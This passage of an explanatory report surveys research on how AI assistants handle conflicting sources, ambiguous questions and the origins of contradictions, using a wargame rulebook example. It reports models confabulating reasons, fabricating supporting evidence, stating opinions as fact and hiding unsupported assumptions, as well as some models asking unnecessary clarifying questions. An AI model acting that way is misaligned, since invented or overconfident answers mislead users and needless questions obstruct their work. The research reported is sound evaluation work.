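Disputed opinions had by far the lowest score with the plain prompt, and they account for all of the pipeline's overall gain, since the other types taken together got slightly worse. The researchers read 40 of this model's failed responses and found that on disputed questions it gave only one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one. For example, one response to a question about where the hot dog originated described only the Chicago-style hot dog and left out the competing claims of Frankfurt and Vienna.

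On questions with no conflict or with outdated information, the model often hedged or offered several answers where one would do. Asking a model to think about conflicts therefore makes it more willing to present both sides, even when there is only one. On conflict-free questions, the pipeline's score fell by 3.7 points, which is about six of the 161 questions and could be chance. With the taxonomy-aware prompt, the score fell by 7.4 points, or about twelve questions.

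Whether these losses are worth accepting depends on what people ask. The pipeline gained 37.1 points on disputed opinions, ten times what it lost on conflict-free questions. If a notebook received only these two kinds of question, the pipeline would lower the average score when conflict-free questions outnumbered the others by more than ten to one. With the taxonomy-aware prompt, the break-even ratio is between four and five to one. Players asking about a rulebook probably exceed both ratios, since most of their questions have a settled answer.

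When the oracle gave the model the right conflict type, the model's score on outdated information and misinformation rose by only 6 points, because it still had to work out which source was outdated or wrong. Similarly, a model that knows one supply rule overrides the other can still apply them in the wrong order.

### When only one answer is right

CONTEXTCONFLICT, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, tests newer models, and three of its six types of conflict have a single right answer. About 70% of its samples keep their original text from ten existing datasets. For most of the rest, GPT-5 wrote conflicting statements or added dates, while the right answers came from the original datasets or from human annotators. These are the shares of correct answers for six of the seven models:

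| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.1% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 27.5% | 19.5% |

Temporal conflicts were the easiest for most models, but they can still require inference. One question asks which university a researcher, Alvaro Mata, attended in 2030. In the first passage, he is at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The second, dated December 2038, is about a celebration of his 14 years at Macquarie University. The model has to subtract 14 from 2038 to work out that he was already at Macquarie in 2030.

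No model reached 50% on inferential conflicts, in which different lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions. In one example, the model must decide whether it is true, false or uncertain that Miroslav Venhoda, a Czech choral conductor, loved music. According to one statement, people who write instructional music books are often enthusiastic about music, and Venhoda wrote such a book. According to another, scholars may study liturgical chant for historical or religious reasons. The expected answer, "uncertain", is reasonable, but neither statement gives much information about Venhoda himself, so some of the low scores may come from debatable questions. Yang and colleagues had two people check each altered logic problem, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

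One published misinformation question is about the diabetes drug metformin. One passage says that it helped to reverse lung scarring in mice, and two say that such drugs don't help. The first passage is genuine, but GPT-5 wrote the other two in the style of research findings. A model that follows the majority gets the question wrong, and a model that relies only on the passages has little evidence of which ones are invented. A wrong choice here isn't always a failure of reasoning, and describing the disagreement would be more honest than guessing confidently.

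These scores also mix the difficulty of the question with the effect of the conflict. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates the two by testing models with and without the conflicting evidence, on a benchmark that combines written text with facts from a knowledge graph. Without a conflict, the small model Qwen3-8B gave exactly the expected answer to 76.3% of questions, compared with 52.4% in one of the benchmark's two conflict settings and 7.6% in the other. Conflict alone can therefore cause most of a model's errors, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers construct the conflict.

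### Measuring how much each passage contributes

For the other half of CONTEXTCONFLICT, the model should write a summary that fairly represents every passage. Accuracy can't measure this, so Yang and colleagues used the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors.

Their method measures how much more predictable the finished answer becomes when each passage is available. A small separate model, Llama 3.2 1B, takes a set S of the passages as input, and v(S) is the average log-probability it assigns to each token in the answer. The closer v(S) is to zero, the better those passages predict the answer. A passage's Shapley value is the average increase in v when it is added to the passages before it, taken over every possible order of the passages.

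With two passages, there are only two orders to consider. Suppose an answer has these invented values:

- v(no passages) = −3.0
- v(passage 1) = −1.2
- v(passage 2) = −2.4
- v(both) = −1.0

Passage 1 raises v by 1.8 when added first and by 1.4 when added second, so its value is the average, 1.6. For passage 2, the increases are 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4. Passage 1 therefore accounts for 80% of the combined contribution of 2.0, and passage 2 for 20%.

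The researchers set negative contributions to zero and convert the shares into a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. They scale it so that 0 means all passages have equal shares and 1 means one passage has the entire share. With two passages, the score is the difference between their shares, which is 0.6 in the example. They call this score Balance, although a higher number means a less balanced answer.

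By this measure, no model came close to using its passages equally. On questions about different people or things with the same name, imbalance ranged from 20.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. On opposing viewpoints, GPT-5's imbalance was 29.8%, which would correspond to a split of about 65 to 35 between two passages. Larger models weren't always more balanced, and good grounding didn't ensure balance. The passages supported 92.5% of the claims in GPT-OSS-20B's summaries of opposing views, but its imbalance was 34.5%.

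People who rated 108 of the summaries agreed only moderately with the measure, about as well as they agreed with each other. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.50 and 0.52 in each case.) The measure is also based on the assumption that equal shares are the goal, which makes sense for two opposed opinions of similar quality but not for a careful study and a careless one.

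### The pull of the first passage

The first passage usually contributed the most to the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B's answers, it accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution on questions about shared names, 38.4% when sources differed in their level of detail, and 35.0% on opposing viewpoints. If the model had used every passage equally, the first would have accounted for about a third, a fifth and slightly over a fifth, respectively, based on the average number of passages. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in all seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

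The first passage might contribute more because it is better, so the researchers shuffled the passages and measured again. "Evidence 1" still contributed the most, with 59.0% on shared names and 47.4% on opposing viewpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, and 55.2% and 46.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the models favor the first position itself. That follows if "Evidence 1" means whichever passage came first after the shuffle, as their interpretation implies. If the label stayed with the passage that was originally first, the result would point to that passage's content.

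Position bias could hurt the player who asks about supply. Rule 9.2, the general rule, will probably rank above rule 3.4 in the search. If the system puts passages in the prompt in order of rank, the general rule comes first and gains an extra advantage. Uploading the series rulebook before the game book could have the same result when a system puts whole documents in the prompt.

Earlier research found a bias in the other direction. According to Triedman and Shmatikov, larger models tested on ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset of 533,000 claims with evidence, favoured later evidence. Model size alone doesn't easily explain the difference, since the bias towards the first passage appears in models from 8 billion parameters up to leading commercial systems. The two projects also used models from different years and measured different things. ConflictBank tested how far models relied on their trained-in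 knowledge or on the evidence supplied, while the Shapley scores measure how much each passage contributed to a summary. Both projects found that order matters, but their results don't support a general rule about which position models favour. For this reason, Triedman and Shmatikov randomised the order of the arguments in their own experiment.

### What happens inside the model

A model that gives a one-sided answer may still have detected the conflict. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of detection in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. They paired each conflicting prompt with a consistent version of the same question, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using only the activations.

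In the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier detected most types of conflict with an AUROC above 0.85 (0.5 is chance). It detected temporal conflicts and shared names earliest, and misinformation and inferential conflicts in later layers. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. So the models often contained information about a conflict that their answers didn't reflect, as with the models that acknowledged incompatible instructions only when asked about them.

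The classifier may have detected the length of the prompt or the number of passages instead of disagreement, because the researchers made many of the consistent versions by deleting the passages that disagreed. Length is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers also kept only one side for news articles with different political slants, yet the classifier did little better than chance on them. These articles seldom contradicted each other outright and differed mostly in their choice and framing of facts. If models represent such differences only weakly, an assistant is unlikely to warn a reader about them.

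The model's activations also showed the bias towards the first passage. The researchers ran the model on each passage separately and averaged the resulting activations. They then ran it on all the passages together. If the model used the passages equally, the combined activation should be close to the average, but it was shifted towards the first passage in every layer.

This suggested a remedy called activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it is writing:

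1. Measure c and μ on a fifth of the data, and average each of them.
2. Calculate the direction from the average c to the average μ, scaled to length 1: u = (μ − c) ÷ ‖μ − c‖.
3. Add u to the activations each time the model generates a token.

The method needs no retraining and no labelled answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential conflicts, from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation and from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts. Imbalance in the summaries fell from 41.5% to 30.8% on shared names. The stronger GPT-OSS-20B gained 10 points on inferential conflicts but less than one point on temporal conflicts, and its imbalance increased slightly when sources differed in level of detail.

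It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from correcting the position bias. Yang and colleagues also tried a method that only makes the model rely more on the prompt as a whole. This raised Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts to 34.7%, achieving about four-fifths of the gain there and roughly three-quarters on inferential conflicts. A weak model's main problem may be that it relies too little on its documents, and the balance between them may matter less.

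Most users also can't use steering because it requires access to a model's activations, which companies like Google don't provide for their commercial models. The researchers tested it only on these two models. Even with steering, Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than the unsteered 70B version on all three kinds of question.

### Reports written from conflicting sources

People also ask assistants for longer texts, such as a summary of everything the sources contain on a subject. *ConflictScore*, from June 2026, offers a way to check whether such a text takes account of disagreement. A language model splits the text into single claims and compares each one with every document separately, labelling the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is

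CS-C = number of conflicted claims ÷ number of all claims,

so a lower score is better. A second score, CS-R, measures how strong the opposition is. For each claim, it divides the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict it, then takes the average. One document against one gives 0.5, while one against nine gives 0.1.

A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, which rewards answers that reconcile their sources. Suppose the documents are the two rulebooks. The claim "an unsupplied unit loses one step" is conflicted because the game book contradicts it for winter. Adding "or two in winter" removes the conflict, because each book then supports part of the claim. An ordinary grounding score would give both versions full marks.

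The researchers first tested whether a model could reliably identify conflicted claims. On 2,293 examples from existing datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 93.5% of the time. The researchers examined 50 of its apparent errors and found that 28 were mistakes or noise in the datasets' labels.

They then took 100 controversial questions with conflicting web pages and asked three models to write a three-paragraph report on the subject of each. One version of the prompt didn't mention conflict. A "balanced" version asked the model to consider all perspectives and hedge accordingly, and a "super-balanced" version gave detailed rules for attributing statements and noting conflicts. These are the shares of conflicted claims:

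| Model | Basic prompt | Balanced | Super-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half the claims in every set of reports were conflicted, and the instructions hardly changed that. For Qwen3-32B, the most detailed instructions gave the worst result. The two GPT-5.4 models are from 2026, which suggests newer models still have this problem. But both are small versions, so the result may not apply to that year's leading models.

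The scoring may also exaggerate the problem. As the researchers point out, a report can present a dispute fairly in two sentences, one for each side. Once the evaluator separates them, each sentence is a claim that some document contradicts. Detailed instructions to attribute every statement encourage this style, so they could make a report fairer but lower its score.

This may explain why the result differs so much from the one in CONFLICTS, where the pipeline doubled Gemini's score on disputed opinions. Both studies drew controversial questions from ConflictingQA, but Cattan and colleagues judged whether a whole answer presented the debate neutrally, while *ConflictScore* judges each claim separately. Cattan and colleagues also prompted the model to identify the type of conflict rather than just to be careful. Together, the results suggest that it is easier to prompt a model to present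 both sides of a dispute than to qualify each statement.

Models answered more accurately with specific feedback about conflicts than with general instructions. *ConflictScore* tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and gave the models ten Google results for each question. Each model answered, checked its answer for conflicted claims, and then answered again using what it found. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only told it to consider the evidence carefully. The other three models gained between 1 and 2.5 points.

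In the 221 cases where Gemini's check found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right ones to wrong ones. For all four models, fewer than 4% of the right answers in such cases became wrong.

One of the spoiled answers was about chewing gum in Singapore. A model had correctly answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal. The check's feedback showed that the model's sources disagreed, but didn't indicate which to trust. It pointed to several authoritative-looking pages that said chewing it was also illegal, and the model changed its answer to agree with them.

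## What does the assistant do when the text or the question is ambiguous?

Sources that agree can still lead to a wrong ruling if the question or one of the rules has more than one reading. In the supply example, both are ambiguous. The player's question doesn't mention the season, and rule 9.2 places the loss "at the end of the turn", though in many wargames a game turn contains two player turns, one for each side. Suppose the unit's owner moves first. If "turn" means the player's turn, the unit loses its step before the opponent attacks. If it means the full game turn, the unit defends at full strength and loses the step afterwards.

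The player knows whether it is winter, so the assistant can ask. Asking what "turn" means would be pointless, because that is what the player needs to know. Only another passage, such as a glossary entry, or a ruling from the publisher can settle the meaning.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, also distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. A vague term has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Turn" is ambiguous because it has two distinct meanings. A rule about "heavy snow" would be vague if neither book said how much snow counts as heavy.

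### Four ways to respond

An assistant can respond to the supply question in four ways, each with a cost:

| Response | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a reading silently | "One step." | Wrong in winter, with no hint that the season matters |
| Choose one and say so | "One step, assuming it isn't winter." | In winter the player has to notice the assumption and ask again |
| Answer for each reading | "One step, or two in winter." | Long and confusing when there are many readings |
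| Ask | "Is it a winter turn?" | Delays the game, and annoys a player whose question was clear |

Answering for each reading works best here because it adds only four words, but it becomes unwieldy when a question is unclear in several respects. The season, the edition and the meaning of "turn" have two readings each, which already gives eight combinations. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) varies the response with the number of options. If there are two or three, the assistant lists each with a short answer. If there are about four to eight, it lists them without answers, and if there are more, it asks an open question.

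Silently choosing one interpretation is the riskiest response because the reader can't tell there was a choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse when a term has several legitimate meanings. They accept that a model often has to settle on one meaning to be useful, but argue that people tend to treat its polished answer as final, whereas they might treat another person's answer as a starting point for discussion. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. Two players who noticed the ambiguity in rule 9.2 could agree on an interpretation before the game, but they may never discuss it if the assistant gives one of them a confident ruling.

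### People who share a name

Questions about a shared name are a simple test of ambiguity, and they make up the ambiguity category of CONTEXTCONFLICT. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia to build WhoQA, a benchmark of 5,152 questions about people, works and places that share a name. For a question about George Washington's occupation, the model receives passages about the first US president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist, and should give each one's occupation.

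All eleven models scored above 91% when they received one passage at a time. With all the passages together, the results varied widely:

| Model | One passage | All passages | All passages, with notice of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97.1% | 53.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 95.5% | 9.9% | 51.9% |

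A response counted as correct only if it covered every answer. The prompt without notice also asked for a "short answer only", which may have discouraged the models from listing several answers.

Pham and colleagues report that models not told about the conflict generally did better on questions with more than four conflicting answers than on those with fewer. They conclude that models are less sensitive to small conflicts. Their figures support this only weakly, though it is plausible, since one conflicting passage is easier to overlook than several. Six of the eleven models did better with more answers, but four of those six were versions of Qwen1.5. Four other models did worse, and Llama 3 70B scored the same. When told about the conflict, seven of ten models did worse with more answers, probably because a longer list of answers is harder to complete.

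Pham and colleagues also read up to 100 responses in which each model had missed every answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to answer in 99% of these, often pointing out that several people shared the name and asking which one the user meant. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8% and often picked one person without mentioning the others. They consider this worse than declining because it can mislead the user.

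### Whether models ask

Later experiments suggest that models recognise more ambiguity than they mention. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models from 2023 to 2025 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just asked for an answer, they typically gave one more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked the most clarifying questions, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved passages made clarifying questions rarer still. Models seem to treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, even if the passages support several readings.

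Some of these direct answers may have been good, because Su and Cardie didn't separate answers that covered every reading from answers that picked one without saying so. He et al. also object that AmbigQA defines ambiguity too broadly. It counts "Who took control of the Italian government in 1922?" as ambiguous because Mussolini and the Fascists are both correct answers, but a model can easily name both in one sentence.

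He and colleagues, who work at IBM, built a stricter test with 383 conversations, some of which came with retrieved passages. In one example, the user asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken, and the passages show that Welsh, Breton and Cornish all descended from it. Other questions only look ambiguous, such as one about "this division" from a user who has already named the division. The prompt explained when to ask for clarification. These are the shares of questions that the models classified correctly:

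| Model | Ambiguous | Clear | Clear, but looks ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, with extra training | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's 2026 model, recognised nearly all the ambiguous questions but also wrongly labelled as ambiguous more than half of the questions that only looked it. The older GPT-4o missed over half of the ambiguous questions. IBM's small Granite model avoided both errors after training on 3,509 similar examples. The test was easier for Granite than for the other models because its training examples came from the same process as the test questions.

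How much harm an assistant does by asking for clarification too often depends on how many questions are unclear. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a classifier marked as underspecified 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, where answers draw on several documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the underspecified questions than on the rest.

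Suppose 16 of a player's 100 questions are ambiguous and the other 84 are clear. An assistant with GPT-5.6 Sol's rates would ask for clarification on about 15 of the ambiguous questions (93.3%) and 23 of the clear ones (27.5%). About three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

A clarifying question can also leave out the right option. When GPT-5.6 Sol had retrieved passages and correctly recognised an ambiguity, its clarifying questions covered only 63.9% of the valid options on average. For example, an assistant might ask a player to choose between the first and second editions when the notebook also contains a third.

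Other tests confirm that models differ in how they ask. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents working on long tasks with missing details, reports that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. A model can also handle some kinds of ambiguity much better than others. In one set of results from *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy ranged from 27.1% to 97.6% across twelve kinds.

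### A well-cited answer to a different question

A wrong guess about the user's meaning can spoil a whole report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) tested three AI agents that search for sources and write long answers. They removed details such as the place, technical terms or desired criteria from research questions, then compared the agents' answers to the incomplete and complete versions.

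When all these details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 12.6% to 18.1% of cases, depending on the benchmark. In 54.7% to 74.3% of cases, its response gave no sign that anything was missing. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked for clarification in at most 2% of cases.

Another model scored how well each answer met the needs of the complete question. On the two benchmarks where the researchers also checked citations, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.524 to 0.377 and from 0.391 to 0.214 when they removed part of the question. The share of its cited documents that supported the text barely changed, from 70.9% to 68.8%, so checking the citations would not have revealed the drop. In one case, the complete question was about using tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question no longer mentioned surgery, DR Tulu focused on patients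 coughing up blood, and its score halved. Some loss was unavoidable because no agent could know what the researchers had removed.

In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice missing details mainly when those details matter most. Stating an assumption still helps users, who can ask again if they see that it is wrong, but the score doesn't measure this benefit.

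### When the supplied text isn't enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, offer a definition that helps to separate ambiguous questions from ambiguous passages. For a question Q and supplied text C, the context is sufficient if and only if there is

an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C.

A text can provide sufficient context for an ambiguous question. If the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the text says that a Mia from New York plays basketball and a Mia from California plays volleyball, the context is sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. But "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

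By this definition, the three supply rules are sufficient for the number of steps, even though the player hasn't mentioned winter. They are not sufficient for the exact timing of the loss unless another passage shows what "turn" means. If none does, the assistant should give both readings instead of a single ruling and explain that the books don't settle the matter.

Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, often gave a wrong answer when the context was insufficient. But such models were still right in 35% to 62% of these cases, so an assistant that always refused would lose many correct answers. These answers are less useful to a player who wants a ruling from the book, because the player can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

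*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested abstention in 20 models on 20 datasets. It distinguishes questions with missing context from questions where the user's intent is unclear. In one example, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. The models struggled on most of the datasets even though caveats and partial answers counted as abstention, and larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones.

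Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt that encouraged abstention helped but didn't solve the problem.

Assistants seem to abstain more easily when the evidence is missing altogether. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets. With a standard search, the assistant refused to answer 76.7% of the time and gave an unsupported wrong answer 12.8% of the time. When it searched with explicit conditions on the words instead, refusals rose to 82.8% and wrong answers fell to 8.3%. The researchers argue that this happened because repeated failed searches are a clearer sign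 of missing evidence than a list of loosely related passages. When a rule is ambiguous, the search doesn't fail. For example, a search for when an unsupplied unit loses its step finds exactly the right rule.

Misleading text doesn't make models abstain either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with one passage that contained a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one and four that contained no answer. As the title indicates, prompting the models to abstain didn't solve the problem.

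### Vague clauses and small changes of wording

Some US judges have asked language models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. One case concerned whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered injuries on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how stable the models' answers are by giving 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, each with nine wordings of the same question. One wording ended in "yes or no", another in "no or yes", and a third asked whether the model agreed that the person was not covered.

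Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario led to the same ruling for all nine wordings of the question. Changing "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" shifted the instruction-trained Llama 70B model's share of "covered" rulings by 46 percentage points.

GPT-4's rulings were more stable than this total suggests. In 125 of the 138 scenarios, at least seven of the nine wordings led to the same ruling. Some wordings would also confuse people, such as asking whether they disagree that John is not covered. But even with the four wordings that most often changed the ruling excluded, the other five all led to the same ruling in only 33% of cases.

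Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages and took each ruling from the probabilities of the first word, not from a reasoned answer, so the percentages don't measure how today's assistants perform. A player could still run a similar check by asking both "Does the loss come before the opponent's turn?" and "Does the loss come after the opponent's turn?"

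A model can also give different answers to the same question about the same text. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 US appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised the facts and each side's best arguments, and the researchers asked three other models which party should win, 20 times per case. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

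A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to each argument. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether the answer treated a restriction as "no more extensive than is necessary". These cases were unusually close, so a plain rule should produce fewer reversals.

### Why agreement doesn't show that a reading is correct

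A player might ask five times what "turn" means, get "the player's turn" every time, and assume that this must be right. But suppose there are two readings, and s is the chance that a single run picks the correct one. If the runs are independent, the chance that two of them agree is

s² + (1 − s)².

If s, the chance that a run picks the right one of two readings, is 0.95, two runs agree 90.5% of the time. If s is 0.05, they agree just as often, but nearly always on the wrong reading. Agreement shows how strongly the model favours a reading, and that preference may come from a habit it learned in training. On the spacecraft rules, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong rulings in all 70 repeated runs.

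The legal experiment shows the same problem on a larger scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the same winner in all 20 runs on 447 of the 500 cases, but only 52.9% of its 10,000 answers matched the court's decision, leaving 4,711 mismatches. The 53 unstable cases can account for at most 19 mismatches each, or 1,007 in total, so at least 3,704 came from cases where Claude never changed its answer. Claude therefore sided with the losing party in every run on at least 186 of those 447 cases, or about 42%. The court's decision isn't a perfect standard, since a judge dissented in every case, but Claude's consistency was a poor guide to the outcome.

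Agreement from a second model is also weaker confirmation than it seems. The three models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time but with the court only 46% to 54% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training makes models answer alike. If two assistants learned from the same online discussions of a wargame, they could misread "turn" in the same way.

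A model can even be consistent without responding to the facts. In the insurance test, each of three models gave the same ruling in all 138 scenarios when the researchers used the basic yes-or-no wording. Those rulings matched the majority of people in some scenarios, but only by coincidence.

When runs disagree, the player learns not to rely on a single answer, but that doesn't prove the rule is ambiguous. All three models changed their answers on only 24 of the 500 legal cases, about twice as many as expected by chance, so most of the instability was specific to one model. The player still has to check whether the rulebook defines "turn", whether the assistant gives one reading of the word or two.

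## Does the assistant explain the origin of a contradiction correctly, or invent one?

A player who learns that the series book gives a loss of one step and the game book gives two may well ask why. The question has two meanings. The player may want to know how the rules fit together, which the books do settle. Or the player may want to know what led the designers to choose two steps, which neither book explains. A good answer covers both:

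"In winter turns, rule 3.4 replaces the usual one-step loss, and under rule 1.1 the game's rules take precedence. Neither book gives a reason for the higher loss."

An assistant explains a contradiction correctly when it gives the real reason the documents differ and cites the passage that shows it. Without the passage, the user can't tell whether the assistant found the reason or guessed it. If no passage shows the reason, the assistant should say that the documents don't contain it.

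### Invented reasons and honest guesses

An assistant may instead supply a reason of its own. These made-up examples would all sound natural to someone who plays wargames:

| What the assistant invents | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An edition history | "Rule 9.2 is from the first edition, and the loss later rose to two steps." | The player drops rule 9.2 and removes two steps in summer too |
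| An erratum | "An official erratum corrected the loss to two steps." | The same, and the opponent asks to see the erratum |
| A designer's intention | "The designers wanted to show how frostbite wore armies down." | The player spares units in towns, where soldiers had shelter |
| A scope | "Rule 9.2 is for infantry, and rule 3.4 is for tanks." | Infantry lose too little in winter, and tanks lose too much in summer |

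In a winter turn, the first three explanations all lead to the right number, so the player has no reason to doubt them until the invented one leads to a wrong ruling in a later turn.

If the assistant writes, "The game book doesn't give a reason, but the higher loss may represent the effects of cold," the player can see that this is a guess. Such guesses can be useful. For example, if the assistant suggests that the two books may come from different editions, the player knows to check the title pages. But if it writes, "The designers doubled the loss to represent the effects of cold," it presents the guess as fact. This is a confabulation, a fluent explanation with no support in the documents, even if it turns out to be true. If the assistant gives a real reason from its training data, such as a designer's comment in an interview, it should add that the reason doesn't come from the player's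 books.

### Why the risk is high

Documents rarely include the reason they differ from other documents. A publisher prints a new number without explaining the change, and a researcher can't discuss a conflicting paper that appears a year later. The assistant's search still finds both documents, so nothing signals that the reason is missing.

Learning and Teaching Consulting's *A Critical Look at NotebookLM* describes an informal trial in which the product filled gaps of this kind. The group, which advises instructors at the University of Michigan, gave NotebookLM a set of university web pages and had it generate podcasts, blog posts and videos. Where the pages lacked a policy or other information, NotebookLM supplied something generic and incorrect. The group gave no counts, and the errors were in the generated media, not the chat.

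Asking "why" adds to the risk because it presupposes that a reason exists. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways that assumed its truth with increasing strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations that support the claim. Models that reasoned before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. With the strongest wording, the range was 37% to 70%.

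The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open models supported a false claim. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a text arguing for the claim. The percentages don't apply here, because the models had no documents to consult and a player's question is much milder than a request like that. But "Why did the second edition raise the loss?" assumes that there was a second edition, and an assistant that accepts this assumption has to invent an explanation for the change.

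An invented reason can also look well sourced. An assistant might answer, "The loss was one step (rule 9.2), but the revised edition raised it to two (rule 3.4)." The citations and numbers are correct, but the revised edition is invented. A player who clicks on rule 3.4 will find the two steps there and may not check further. The legal research tool's false claim that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court was a similar mistake, because both decisions were real but the reversal was invented.

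### A newsroom test of three products

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) measured how often popular products add unsupported statements to answers about a collection of documents. To imitate a journalist's research, they collected 300 documents about the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five prompts, ranging from a broad question about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. They tested each product on these prompts with 10, 100 and 300 documents, though ChatGPT's project feature accepted at most 100.

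The researchers tested NotebookLM and Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025 and ChatGPT, with GPT-5, in August. One researcher checked each sentence of the responses for hallucinations, which the paper defines as plausible but unsupported statements. Hallucinations appeared in 12 of the 40 responses, including 2 of the 15 from NotebookLM (13%) and 40% of those from each of the other two products.

The models rarely invented names or numbers. Most errors were unsupported interpretations, mainly of two types. In the first, the model made up a description of a source, such as that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was meant for lawyers. In the second, it presented an opinion as fact. For example, it stated a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as undisputed, and it repeated a concern quoted in a news article as its own claim. Sometimes the model hedged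 with a phrase such as "is seen as" but didn't say who saw it that way, which is too vague to count as a labelled guess.

Either type of error could produce a false origin. If an assistant describes rule 9.2 as a simplified rule for beginners, it could use that description to explain why rule 3.4 is harsher. If a notebook contains a forum post in which a player speculates that the publisher changed the loss after playtesting, the assistant might drop the attribution and report the change as fact. ChatGPT came close to inventing an origin when it presented the proposed ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, a motive that wasn't in the cited source.

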